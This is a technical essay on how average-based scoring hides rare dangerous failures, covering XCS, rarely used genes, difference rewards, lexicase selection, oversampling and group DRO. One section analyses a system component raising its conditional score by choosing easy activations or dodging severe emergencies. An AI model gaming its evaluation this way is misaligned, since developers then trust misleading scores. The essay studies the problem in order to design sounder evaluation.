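XCS can identify a bad rule only by comparing it with a competitor. Lanzi points out in *Using Raw Accuracy to Estimate Classifier Fitness in XCS* that a rule which is alone in its niche gets a high fitness even if it is inaccurate, because its relative accuracy is its own accuracy divided by itself. If the warning rule hasn't evolved yet, the general rule is the only one that recommends driving on when a person is in the way. XCS uses that rule's prediction of 900 without discounting it for inaccuracy, compares it with 100 for stopping, and drives on. Step 1 won't create the missing rule, because the match set already contains a rule for each action. The warning rule has to arise by mutation or recombination, which can take a long time in a rare niche.

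The obvious fix is to base fitness on κ instead of κ′. Lanzi describes four ways to do this. One did best on the simplest problems, where it learned faster than the original and produced the most compact rule sets. On harder problems, Wilson's relative accuracy led to faster learning but with a larger population, and Lanzi judged it the best compromise overall.

Noise causes a different problem. Kovacs shows how to construct overgeneral rules that are still fit under XCS, by making reward vary more in some states than in others. Suppose that driving on with a person in the way earns 500 half of the time, because the person steps aside, and loses 500 the other half. The average is still 0, but the warning rule now has an error of 500. The general rule's error stays at 180, because it mostly applies in clear aisles, where reward varies little. By the formula in step 5, XCS rates the general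 rule as about 165 times as accurate as the warning rule, even though the warning rule is correct. Accidents often have erratic consequences, so this may be a common problem for systems that learn about danger.

Rarity itself is the most serious difficulty. A rule that earns R in most of its visits and 0 in a share f of them has a mean absolute error of

2 × f × (1 − f) × R

With R = 1,000 and f = 1 in 10, this gives the 180 above. With f = 1 in 10,000, it gives 0.2, which is below the usual threshold of ε₀ = 1, so XCS classes the rule as perfectly accurate. According to *Evolutionary rule-based systems for imbalanced data sets* (Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla, 2008), XCS can avoid overgeneral rules as long as common cases outnumber rare ones by no more than 2R/ε₀, or 2,000 to 1 at these settings.

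Beyond that limit, the general rule has an advantage over the two exact rules. Wilson argued that when two rules are equally accurate, the more general one acts in more niches, so it reproduces more often and eventually displaces the other. This usually keeps the rule set compact, but here it would eliminate the exact rules. Lowering ε₀ to 0.1 would extend the limit to 20,000 to 1, but a stricter threshold also classes more correct rules as inaccurate when rewards are noisy.

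Grading a component only where it acts still averages its score over all the situations in which it acts. The general rule acts on every visit, so its one dangerous situation gets lost in that average, just as it would in the score of a whole system. Conditional grading therefore works best for components that act in only a few kinds of situations.

XCS can miss the fault even within the limit, because its error estimate is a running average that gives recent visits more weight. With β = 0.2, a rule that has always earned 1,000 and then fails once gets an error of 200. After 34 further successes, the estimate is back below 1. XCS will therefore nearly always class a rule that fails once in 1,000 visits as accurate. With a much smaller β, the failure would affect the estimate for longer, but every rule would be slower to learn.

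Rules in rare niches also get fewer chances to reproduce. XCS runs the genetic algorithm in a niche only if enough time has passed since the niche's rules last took part in it. If the minimum is 100 steps, rules in a niche that comes up every second step reproduce about once in 100 steps, and rules in one that comes up once in 10,000 steps reproduce at every visit. Rules in the common niche still reproduce 100 times as often, compared with 5,000 times as often without the minimum. *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (2014) describes the result in a maze, where a learner visits states near the goal more often than distant ones. Overgeneral rules can come to dominate because the frequent visits give them more updates and more offspring.

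Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla proposed a correction that uses the overgeneral rules. Such a rule covers both the common and the rare cases in its neighbourhood, so XCS can estimate the local imbalance by counting how many of each the rule has matched. If the ratio is within the limit and the rule has more copies than average, XCS adjusts β and the reproduction interval to suit that ratio. The population must also be large enough to hold rules for the rare cases, and the required size grows in proportion to the imbalance. The 2014 paper notes that this correction works only for tasks with two classes.

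Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla (2008) found in *Mining Imbalanced Data with Learning Classifier Systems* that XCS tended to evolve a large proportion of overgeneral rules when the imbalance was moderate or high. *Facetwise analysis of XCS for problems with class imbalances*, by Orriols-Puig, Bernadó-Mansilla and colleagues (2009), identified five elements that a system needs to get right, and reported that a properly configured XCS solved highly unbalanced problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve. On real data, the 2008 article on imbalanced data sets found learning classifier systems among the most robust of the methods it compared. Resampling improved all of those methods, and oversampling the rare class worked somewhat better on average.

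### Genes that organisms seldom use

Some genes are natural examples of components that a whole-system score measures poorly. Natural selection acts mainly through the survival and reproduction of whole organisms. A gene affects survival and reproduction only when cells express it, or use it to make its product, and an organism may express some genes only under starvation or attack.

Suppose a population expresses a gene in a share q of its generations. A harmful variant of that gene lowers reproduction by a fraction s in those generations and does nothing in the others, so selection against it has an average strength of q × s. Meanwhile, mutation creates new harmful copies at a rate μ. In an organism with one copy of each gene, the harmful variants settle where the two processes balance:

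share of harmful variants ≈ μ / (q × s)

If μ is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1%, the share of harmful variants is 0.1% for a gene expressed in every generation and 10% for a gene expressed in one generation in a hundred. If the gene is expressed in fewer than one generation in a thousand, mutation adds harmful variants faster than selection removes them, and they take over. In a small population, chance can spread them even sooner.

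The same reasoning applies to genes that only some individuals express. *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression*, a paper on social insects such as ants, describes a general model in which selection on a gene weakens once some castes stop using it, so mildly harmful variants accumulate faster.

*Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (De Oliveira, Morales and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that lives as a single cell for many generations. When food runs out, the cells gather into a multicellular body, where some die to form a stalk and others become spores. The researchers identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their expression in this social stage. They compared these genes' sequences across 67 wild strains with those of 10,000 random sets of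 genes of the same size.

The social genes varied more between strains, and more of them were clearly damaged. Seventy-nine had a mutation that cuts the gene's product short in at least one strain, while 95% of the random groups had between 46 and 72 such genes. Twelve social genes were partly or completely deleted, compared with an expected 2 to 10.

De Oliveira and colleagues found evidence against two explanations other than weak selection. The first was that the genes vary because cells continually compete over which of them become spores. That competition should leave signs of selection maintaining alternative versions of the genes, and the researchers found no excess of such signs. The second was that the social genes matter less. The extra variation remained when the researchers kept only genes that evolution had conserved, or removed those with the lowest expression. It also appeared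 in non-social genes that the amoeba seems to express only under special conditions. A follow-up, *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection*, found that the social genes were also closer to neutral in their choice between DNA spellings of the same protein building block.

Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, asked the same question about the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. They combined expression data from over 300 published studies covering more than 200 treatments, such as cold, drought and infection. They scored each gene from 0 (expressed equally in all treatments) to 1 (expressed in only one). They also measured how much each gene's protein sequence varied within the species and how far it had diverged from that of a related plant.

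In leaves, the quarter of genes with the most treatment-specific expression had diverged about 2.4 times as much as the least specific quarter, and varied about 2.3 times as much within the species. These ratios overstate the effect. After Roberts and Josephs allowed for expression level, gene length and other influences, the correlation with specificity was only about 0.1 for either measure, and slightly higher once they corrected for differences between laboratories. In a smaller, balanced set of five treatments, the relation held for flowers and fruit but mostly disappeared in other tissues.

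Roberts and Josephs could not determine the direction of causation either, because weak selection may come first and allow a gene's expression to become specialised. Neither study measured q directly, so their results support the claim that disuse weakens selection but do not confirm the exact formula.

Something similar could happen to an AI system that developers keep retraining for other purposes. Each round of training may disturb behaviour that matters only in emergencies, and few emergencies occur that would correct the problem. The comparison is loose, because mutations are random and training updates are not, but it is still a reason to retest a fallback after every update, even one that wasn't meant to affect it.

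### When hard cases make a good component look bad

Emergency components work in bad conditions, so a raw conditional score can understate their value. Suppose an emergency controller averages 0.4 when active, while the system as a whole averages 0.95. If the same emergencies would have averaged 0.1 without the controller, it raises their average score by 0.3, and a developer who removed it because of its low score would make the system worse.

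A component that influences when it acts can also raise its score without doing better work. If this controller takes over in nine easy episodes for every real emergency, and each easy episode scores 0.95 with or without it, its conditional score rises from 0.4 to 0.895, even though it still adds 0.3 per emergency and nothing elsewhere.

Avoiding the worst cases has a similar effect. Suppose half of the emergencies are mild and half are severe, and the controller raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.7 in the mild ones and from 0 to 0.1 in the severe ones. If it stops responding to the severe ones, its conditional score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but its average benefit over all emergencies falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

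David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a remedy around 2000 while studying how to reward the members of a group that work towards a common goal. Their difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if one component had done something else:

D = G(what happened) − G(the same episode with the component's action replaced by a default)

G is the reward of the whole system. The default might be to do nothing or to leave the main controller in charge. In the emergencies above, D averages 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. In an episode where the controller's presence changes nothing, D is 0.

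The second term doesn't depend on what the component did, so when the component switches actions, D changes by exactly as much as G. A component therefore can't raise its own score at the system's expense. Much of the variation that the component can't control appears in both terms and cancels. Averaged over all episodes, D equals the component's contribution to average reward, but without the noise from thousands of ordinary episodes that makes this contribution hard to measure directly.

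Dividing the total by the number of activations brings back part of the bias. The controller that avoids severe emergencies has a mean D of 0.5 per activation, compared with 0.3 for the one that responds to all of them. Developers can prevent this by keeping the trigger fixed while they compare controllers. If the component controls when it acts, they need to compare total difference rewards over the same episodes, including those in which it did not act.

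Scoring a chatbot's safety filter only on the answers it blocks can favor a filter that does much less good. Suppose the chatbot writes 100 harmful answers in a million conversations, and that blocking a harmful answer gains 100 units while blocking a harmless one loses 1. A cautious filter blocks 10 answers, all harmful, for a benefit of 1,000 units, or 100 per block. A broader filter blocks 95 harmful and 95 harmless answers, for a benefit of 9,405 units, or about 50 per block. The cautious filter scores about twice as high per block, even though the broader one has more than nine times the total benefit. The per-block score leaves out the 90 harmful answers that the cautious filter let through.

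Developers mainly need a way to find out what the default would have led to. This is fairly easy for a filter, because a grader can read the blocked answer, though nobody knows what the user would have done with it. For a robot, developers need a simulator, because switching off a real emergency controller at random would usually be too dangerous. The simulator must be able to return to the moment of activation and run the episode again without the controller. Only episodes in which the controller acted need a rerun, so with an activation rate of 1 in 10,000, a billion simulated episodes would require 100,000 reruns.

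Rerunning from the moment of activation also misses anything the component changed earlier. If the main controller learned to drive faster because the fallback usually prevents a crash, the fallback may be preventing accidents in emergencies it helped cause. Detecting this requires comparing whole episodes from systems trained with and without the fallback.

Difference rewards can also undervalue components that back each other up. Suppose a system has two emergency controllers and either one alone can raise the reward from 0.1 to 0.4. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of 0, but a developer who removed both on that evidence would lose 0.3 in reward. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a component's added value over every order in which the components could join the system. It would credit each controller with 0.15. However, it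 requires the reward for every combination of components, or 1,024 combinations for ten components, so developers may prefer to test removing likely backups together.

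## Selecting candidates case by case instead of by total score

Developers who choose between whole candidates can also avoid averaging by comparing them on one test case at a time. The best-known method is lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 to pick the parents of each new generation in genetic programming, where an evolutionary algorithm breeds computer programs.

### How lexicase selection picks a parent

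Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, give the basic algorithm:

1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the test cases.
2. Take the first case and remove every candidate that does worse on it than the best candidate in the pool.
3. Do the same with the next case, and continue until one candidate remains.
4. If several candidates remain after the last case, pick one of them at random.

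The algorithm reshuffles the cases each time it picks a parent, so every case comes first some of the time. The only candidate to pass a given case will therefore win occasionally, however badly it does on the other cases. Every candidate the algorithm picks is the best, or tied for the best, on at least one case. The algorithm also never picks a dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every case and beats on at least one (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection*, 2023).

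Tournament selection, the usual alternative, draws a few candidates at random and picks the one with the best total score. In a tournament of seven, a candidate from the worse half of the population can win only if all seven come from that half, which happens about 0.8% of the time.

### A ten-case example

Suppose a test has nine ordinary cases and one dangerous one, and the developer has two candidates:

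| Cases | Number | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| Ordinary | 4 | Passes | Fails |
| Dangerous | 1 | Fails | Passes |

Candidate A passes nine of ten cases and candidate B passes six, including the one A fails, so selecting by total score always picks A. Lexicase selection considers the cases in random order and eliminates a candidate that fails a case the other passes. The five cases that both pass eliminate neither, so the first of the other five to come up decides the winner. A passes four of those and B passes one, so B wins one time in five.

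Now suppose the test has 999 ordinary cases in the same proportions, so that B passes 555 and fails 444, and still only one dangerous case. The candidates then differ on 445 cases, and B's chance of being selected falls to 1 in 445. Lexicase selection removes the averaging, but a kind of case that appears often in the test set still has more influence than one that appears once. The algorithm also doesn't take harm into account, so B would have the same chance if the case that only it passes were trivial.

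An evolutionary algorithm picks many parents, which gives B more chances to be selected. With 1,000 parents per generation, lexicase selection would pick B about twice on average and miss it in roughly one generation in ten. With 100 parents, it would miss B in about 80% of generations. Extra copies of B in the population wouldn't help, because they would all lose to A on the same shuffles.

*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (Hernandez, Saini and Moore, 2024) studied this effect with artificial candidates that could each do well on only one of 100 kinds of case. With one test case of each kind and a population of 5,000, evolution produced a near-perfect specialist for all 100 kinds in every run. Adding 100 or 200 duplicates of randomly chosen cases reduced the highest number of near-perfect specialists. With 400 duplicates, the population of 5,000 did worse than populations of 500 and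 1,000. All runs had the same computing budget, which left the largest population only 600 generations to improve its specialists.

### What happens when specialists cannot reproduce

An earlier run gave Helmuth and his co-authors reason to suspect that specialists matter. In that run, 45 correct programs appeared in the same generation, all with the same parent. Both that parent and its own parent were in the worst quarter of their generations by total error.

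To test the idea, Helmuth and colleagues ranked each generation by total error and let only the top portion compete to become parents, varying that portion from 10% to 100% of the population. The candidates were programs for eight exercises like those in introductory textbooks. A run succeeded only if it produced a program that passed every training case and every case in a larger, unseen set.

Stricter filtering led to significantly fewer successes on all eight problems under lexicase selection, but had no significant effect on any of them under tournament selection. Without the filter, lexicase selection took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population. Tournament selection took 3.3%, which was above the theoretical 0.8% because of ties in total error. So a fairly small share of the parents seems to have made a large difference to how often lexicase selection succeeded.

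On seven of the eight problems, the filter also reduced diversity, measured as the share of programs in the population that behaved differently from one another. On the eighth, Vector Average, removing the worst programs increased diversity as long as at least 30% survived, but successes still fell. Diversity alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of specialists. The filter also left fewer candidates to choose from, which may account for part of the decline. The comparison with tournament selection can't show whether it does, because tournaments rarely pick low-ranking candidates.

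Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023), in *Particularity*, turn the idea into a general design principle that a system should adapt to each challenge, and each combination of challenges, as independently as possible, and avoid averaging over them. XCS applies a related idea by making rules compete only with others that acted in the same situation.

Natural selection is one of their examples, because an organism has to overcome the challenges it meets but may be very bad at others. As with the amoeba's social genes, though, natural selection preserves a rare ability only if the challenge that requires it keeps appearing.

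Spector and his co-authors also describe gradient lexicase selection, which applies lexicase selection to neural networks. It trains several copies of a network on different parts of the data, uses lexicase selection to choose one, and starts the next round from that copy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, it raised accuracy by 0.32 to 0.68 percentage points over ordinary training for six of seven network designs. For example, ResNet18 went from 94.82% to 95.35%. The seventh, MobileNetV2, dropped from 94.37% to 93.97%. These figures are average accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the networks got better at rare images.

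### Tolerances, batches and samples

The basic algorithm keeps only candidates that tie exactly for the best result on each case. If scores are continuous, exact ties are rare, so the first case usually decides which candidate is selected. Epsilon lexicase selection also keeps candidates whose score is within a margin ε of the best. Its designers based ε on the median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the population's scores vary on a case (*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, 2025).

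This margin can help a candidate that does well on every case but is best on none. Suppose A and B score 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, while a third candidate, C, scores 0.95 on each of the ten cases. C has the highest total, 9.5, but basic lexicase selection never picks it because A or B beats it on every case. With ε = 0.1, C survives every case and always wins, because the dangerous case eliminates A and the four cases that B fails eliminate B. But the margin can also hide a danger. If C scores 0.95 on the dangerous case because it causes an accident in one run out of 20, an ε of 0.1 treats it as no worse than B on that case.

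Batch lexicase selection divides the cases into groups and filters the candidates on one group at a time, using their average score within the group. Its effect on a rare case depends on the grouping. If the dangerous case shares a group with four ordinary ones, two of which B fails, A beats B on that group because A passes four of the five cases and B passes only three. If the dangerous case has its own group and all the ordinary cases form another, B beats A half of the time, even with 999 ordinary cases, but someone has to know which case to separate.

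Weighting the shuffle so that some cases are more likely to come early requires the same knowledge. In the large test, B would win half the time if the dangerous case were 444 times as likely as any other single case to be picked at each draw.

Lexicase selection can be slow because it repeats the filtering for every parent. Ding and colleagues made selection up to ten times as fast by estimating each candidate's chance of winning just once per generation. Their method divides the credit for each case among the candidates that tie for best on it, in proportion to how many cases each is best on. This formula gives B a 30% chance in the ten-case test and about 20% in the large one, far above its true chance of 1 in 445. B's estimate is high because B gets credit for the many ordinary cases that both it and A pass.

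Random downsampling also saves computing time by testing each generation on a new random sample of the cases. With samples of 10%, evolution can run for about ten times as many generations on the same budget. In the large test, the dangerous case would be missing from nine samples out of ten. In those generations, A passes every case that B passes and usually about 44 more, so B can't be selected. When the sample includes the dangerous case, B's chance of being selected rises to about 1 in 45. Averaged over all generations, B's chance is almost the same as with the full set of cases, but B will probably have died out before the dangerous case comes up again.

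Spector and his co-authors argue that rapidly changing samples usually do little harm, because many cases test nearly the same behaviour and can substitute for one another. But no other case can substitute for a dangerous case that is the only one of its kind.

Informed downsampling is designed to keep distinct cases in the sample by checking which candidates pass each case and favoring cases that different groups of candidates pass. To save time, the check can be limited to 1% of the parents and run once every 10 or 100 generations. The dangerous case would stand out if most candidates passed the ordinary cases and failed this one. But if the parents checked also fail many other cases, the dangerous case looks the same as the other unsolved ones.

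Spector and colleagues' table gives the number of successful runs out of 100 on each of eight programming problems. Its informed samples come from checking 1% of the parents every ten generations.

| Problem | All cases | Random 5% | Informed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 24 | 25 | 100 |
| Find Pair | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Fizz Buzz | 13 | 64 | 94 |
| Fuel Cost | 41 | 72 | 85 |
| GCD | 20 | 74 | 67 |
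| Grade | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scrabble Score | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Small or Large | 34 | 93 | 69 |

On Count Odds and Scrabble Score, random samples did no better than the full set, but informed samples did far better. That would make sense if a few unusual cases mattered most in those problems, though the totals alone can't show whether they did. On Small or Large, random samples did better than informed ones. Checking every parent in every generation worked badly on several problems, with only 2 successes on Fizz Buzz, probably because the checks used up the budget.

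Downsampling may also remove much of the reason for using lexicase selection. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, compared epsilon lexicase with tournament selection on symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data. Without downsampling, tournament selection was significantly worse on two of the three main synthetic problems. With 10% samples, the two methods performed about equally well, and tournament selection ran much faster. Spector and his co-authors had cited results in which methods based on total scores gained less from downsampling than lexicase selection did, so whether downsampling closes the gap may depend on the task. Geiger and her co-authors also measured success by mean squared error, which can hide a large error on a rare input.

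### Combining specialists into a finished system

B may be a valuable parent, but no developer should release it, because it fails four of the nine ordinary cases. Lexicase selection only chooses parents, so mutation and recombination still have to combine B's ability to handle the dangerous case with A's ability to handle the rest, and they may fail. Helmuth and colleagues leave open how specialists give rise to general solutions, and suggest designing recombination methods with specialists in mind.

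Few studies from 2025 and 2026 apply case-by-case selection to reinforcement learning or language models, and the main ones don't measure rare, dangerous failures. In *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged runner to get past five obstacles, including a wall, a low tunnel and a staircase with holes. Agents trained on one obstacle almost completely failed on the others. The researchers compared tournament selection with epsilon lexicase selection, treating each obstacle as a case.

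The experiment compared both selection methods on two kinds of agent. One used a single set of programs to control the runner's joints. The other could also contain several such controllers, plus programs that selected which one to use. Lexicase selection made both kinds better at individual obstacles. When the test covered all five obstacles, the agents that could switch between controllers did significantly better under lexicase selection than any other combination of agent and selection method. Preserving specialists seems to have helped most when the system could use each one where it was needed. However, every obstacle appeared equally often in training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a rare one.

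For language models, researchers have mostly used case-by-case selection to improve prompts, the written instructions a model receives. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts and repeatedly picks one for another language model to revise, based on the mistakes made with it. It excludes dominated prompts, then picks each remaining prompt with a probability proportional to the number of cases on which it has the best score or ties for it. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the prompt with the best average.

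GEPA's rule gives B a different chance of being picked than lexicase selection does. In the ten-case example, A is best or tied on nine cases and B on six, so GEPA would pick B 6 times in 15. In the large test, B would still have a 36% chance. The dangerous case keeps B from being dominated, but nearly all of B's chance comes from the ordinary cases it shares with A. A candidate that passed only the dangerous case would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked under either method.

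*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses lexicase selection for prompts. It picks 80% of parent prompts this way and the rest at random. It also keeps any improved prompt that solves a training example no other stored prompt solves. Over 14 tasks, SEPO averaged 61.9% accuracy with one small language model and 73.3% with another, 3.1 and 2.2 points higher than GEPA. SEPO also edits prompts differently from GEPA, so we can't determine from this comparison how much lexicase selection contributed.

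GEPA has an optional step that merges parts of prompts from different lines of descent, with mixed results. Merging raised the average score across six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges were badly timed for Qwen3 8B.

When the search ends, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score, as does *AdaGEPA* (2026), a later variant. If the search had produced only A and B, it would return A, even though it had preserved B throughout. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses a version that returns several leading prompts, which could keep B available, but the system would then need a way to decide when to use it. A developer could also reject every candidate that fails the dangerous case before comparing averages. In the example, this would leave only B, so the search would have to continue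 until it found a candidate that also handled the ordinary cases.

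## Giving rare scenarios more weight in training

A developer who knows which scenario is dangerous can run it more often in training or give each occurrence more weight. This requires only one policy, not a population of candidates. Some developers use scenario-weighted training to get a less noisy estimate of the ordinary average reward, while others use it to replace that average with a different goal. The two procedures differ by a single multiplication, so it is easy to do one while intending the other.

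### Corrected and uncorrected oversampling

Let p(s) be a scenario's natural frequency and q(s) the share of training episodes in which the developer runs it. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) leaves average reward unchanged:

average reward = Σ p(s) × r(s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × r(s)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. A developer can sample episodes at the rates q(s), multiply each reward by its weight, and still get the natural average in the long run. This works as long as q(s) is above zero for every scenario that occurs in the world.

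Suppose a scenario occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes and the developer samples it in half of training episodes. Its weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and the weight of every other episode is 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2. Policy A from the earlier example earns 0.900 in ordinary episodes and loses 100 in the rare scenario. With these weights, half of its episodes count as 1.80 and half as −0.02, which gives the true average of 0.890. Without them, its average is −49.55.

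Leaving out the correction has the same effect as making everything that happens in the rare scenario count 9,999 times as much as before. This changes the best policy only if the policy has to compromise between scenarios. If it can recognise the rare scenario and respond to it separately, the best response there is the same whatever the weights.

When rare and common scenarios look alike, the policy has to compromise between them. Suppose a delivery robot sees a blurred shape that is a person 1 time in 10,000. The penalty is 0.01 for stopping and 50 for driving on if the shape is a person. At natural frequencies, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.005, so a policy trained on the average drives on. If people are oversampled to make up half of the training cases, with no correction, the expected penalty for driving on rises to 25, and the robot learns to stop for every blurred shape.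 Whether this is an improvement depends on whether 50 was a reasonable penalty for hitting a person.

The correction also cancels much of the gain in learning speed. In the earlier model of fading training signals, a policy needed 90 million updates to reduce its failure rate from 1% to 0.1% in a scenario this rare. Sampling the scenario half the time without the correction cuts this to 18,000 updates. With the correction, the scenario comes up 5,000 times as often but each occurrence counts 1/5,000 as much, so the average update is as weak as before. Updates are less noisy if the developer chooses the sampling rates well, which may allow a higher learning rate.

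### Sampling rates that reduce noise

Let m(s) be the mean squared reward in scenario s. The variance of a single weighted reward is

Σ p(s)² × m(s) / q(s) − (average reward)²

and it is smallest when q(s) is proportional to p(s) × √m(s). A scenario should therefore take up a share of the samples that matches its frequency times the typical size of its reward or loss.

For policy A, this product is about 0.90 for ordinary episodes and 0.01 for the rare scenario, so the best sampling rate for the scenario is about 1.1%. Over 1,000 episodes, the standard error of A's average is 0.032 at the natural rate, 0.029 at a rate of one half, and 0.006 at 1.1%. Sampling at one half hardly helps because it wastes episodes on the rare scenario and doubles the weight of the rest. It does avoid missing the scenario entirely, as natural sampling usually does. A developer who can choose the scenario directly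 could also run exactly 500 episodes of each kind, which removes the only noise in this example, the chance variation in how many episodes of each kind are run.

Because q(s) is in the denominator, a poor choice can make the variance very large. Suppose a developer spends 99.9% of episodes on a rare scenario that turns out to be harmless. Each remaining episode then has a weight of about 1,000, and a batch of 1,000 episodes contains only one of these on average. For a policy that always earns 0.9, the estimate will usually be near 0, 0.9 or 1.8, and near 0 in 37% of batches.

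Long episodes make this worse, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If a fault has a 1% chance of occurring at each step and the developer raises this to 50% in the simulator, a step without a fault has a weight of 1.98, and a 20-step episode without a fault has a weight of about 860,000. In the real world, 82% of 20-step episodes have no fault, but in the simulator only about one in a million does. The estimate is right on average, but almost every batch lacks the fault-free episodes that are most common in the real world.

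### Oversampling in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies events that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind or a broken network link. It assumes that the developer knows how often the event occurs and can change that rate in a simulator. If all rewards are positive, the best sampling rate for the event equals its share of the total value the agent can expect. The paper's algorithm starts by sampling the event half the time. It continually estimates how much value comes from the event and from normal operation, and adjusts the sampling rate to match the event's estimated share. The rate never reaches 0 or 1, so the agent keeps experiencing both.

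Frank and colleagues tested their algorithm on small random problems where the rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step. It was more accurate than the standard learning method, even when the standard method was given 2,300 times as many steps. They then simulated a telecommunications network joining ten cities through nine links, in which each link failed about once in four years. They put the daily chance of at least one failure at 0.00896, although nine links each failing once in four years would give about 0.006. The algorithm raised this chance to 0.155, so each link failed about every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the standard method took much longer to reach the same estimate.

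That algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) trains the policy and the sampling rates together. It alternates between making a corrected update to the policy and changing the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of the policy updates. The developer doesn't have to say which events matter, but the simulator needs adjustable settings that can produce them.

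One test used a version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must get up a steep hill. In 1% of episodes the landscape shifted, so the car had to change direction at different points, and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. The ordinary method learned to handle normal episodes but barely improved the overall average, which depended mostly on the rare ones. OFFER eventually sampled the rare event about 80% of the time and learned to handle it, but it learned more slowly on normal episodes.

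In a second version, the policy could not tell which kind of episode it was in. OFFER then sampled the rare event about 90% of the time. It soon caught up with the ordinary method even on normal episodes, because the two kinds were similar enough that practice on one helped with the other. These rates are close to what the variance rule suggests. If the policy does equally badly in both kinds of episodes, the rare ones account for about 91% of the expected penalty.

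OFFER also sets a separate learning rate for each of the policy's parameters. Ciosek and Whiteson consider this essential, because parameters that matter only in the rare event may receive updates of a very different size from the others. The separate rates may also explain how a corrected method could learn so much faster here, despite the weak average update described above. A successor, *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018), also maximises the natural average, but at each training step it chooses the sampling distribution expected to give the largest improvement.

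*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied corrected oversampling to mobile computing. A phone or car can offload computing to a nearby server, and the network operator moves the user's service between servers as the user travels. A server fails in 1% of time steps, and the operator can pay to keep a backup copy of the service. In one simulation with nine servers and a failure cost of 15,000, the trained system valued a backup on a different server at −15.1, no backup at −75.2, and a backup on the same server as the original at −81.2. It had correctly learned that a backup on the same server adds expense without providing any protection.

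The policies trained with oversampling had lower average costs than those trained the ordinary way, and much lower costs when servers failed. In the larger simulations, their costs were higher during normal operation because of storing and moving backups. The lower overall average suggests that using backups was already better under the original objective, and that ordinary training had failed to find this strategy. But Siew and colleagues note that the ordinary methods learned little more than random behaviour and kept moving services unnecessarily, so a better-trained comparison policy would probably have narrowed the gap.

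### Group distributionally robust optimisation

All of these methods keep the natural average as their goal. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces it with the loss in whichever group of cases the model handles worst:

minimise, over models, the largest of the groups' mean losses

Loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical algorithm for large networks:

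1. Divide the training data into groups and give each group a weight v, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model to reduce the loss on the example, with the size of the update proportional to the group's new weight.
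5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose ordinary and dangerous cases form two groups with equal weights, and the model has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary cases and 2.0 on dangerous ones. With η = 0.1, one example from each group raises the dangerous group's weight from 0.50 to about 0.55. After ten examples from each, it would be 0.87 if the losses stayed the same. As training reduces the loss on dangerous cases, their weight grows more slowly, and it starts to fall once ordinary cases have the higher loss.

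This procedure does not use the natural frequency p(s), so a scenario that occurs once in ten million episodes can receive as much weight in training as one that occurs in every second episode, provided that someone has defined it as a group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, so a network can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the network decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the pictures are of blond men. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are misleading clues.

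At first, group DRO had little effect on two of the three tasks. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI, though it rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds. The networks had memorised the training data, reaching at least 99% training accuracy in every group. Because the training loss was almost zero in every group, the algorithm had nothing to correct. The networks still failed on many new examples from the rare groups.

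Strong regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly, solved much of this problem. Sagawa and colleagues used a large penalty on the size of the network's parameters, or stopped training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0% for ordinary training, also stopped early. A network that can't fit all its training data will make errors on some of it, and training for average performance concentrates those errors in the rare groups.

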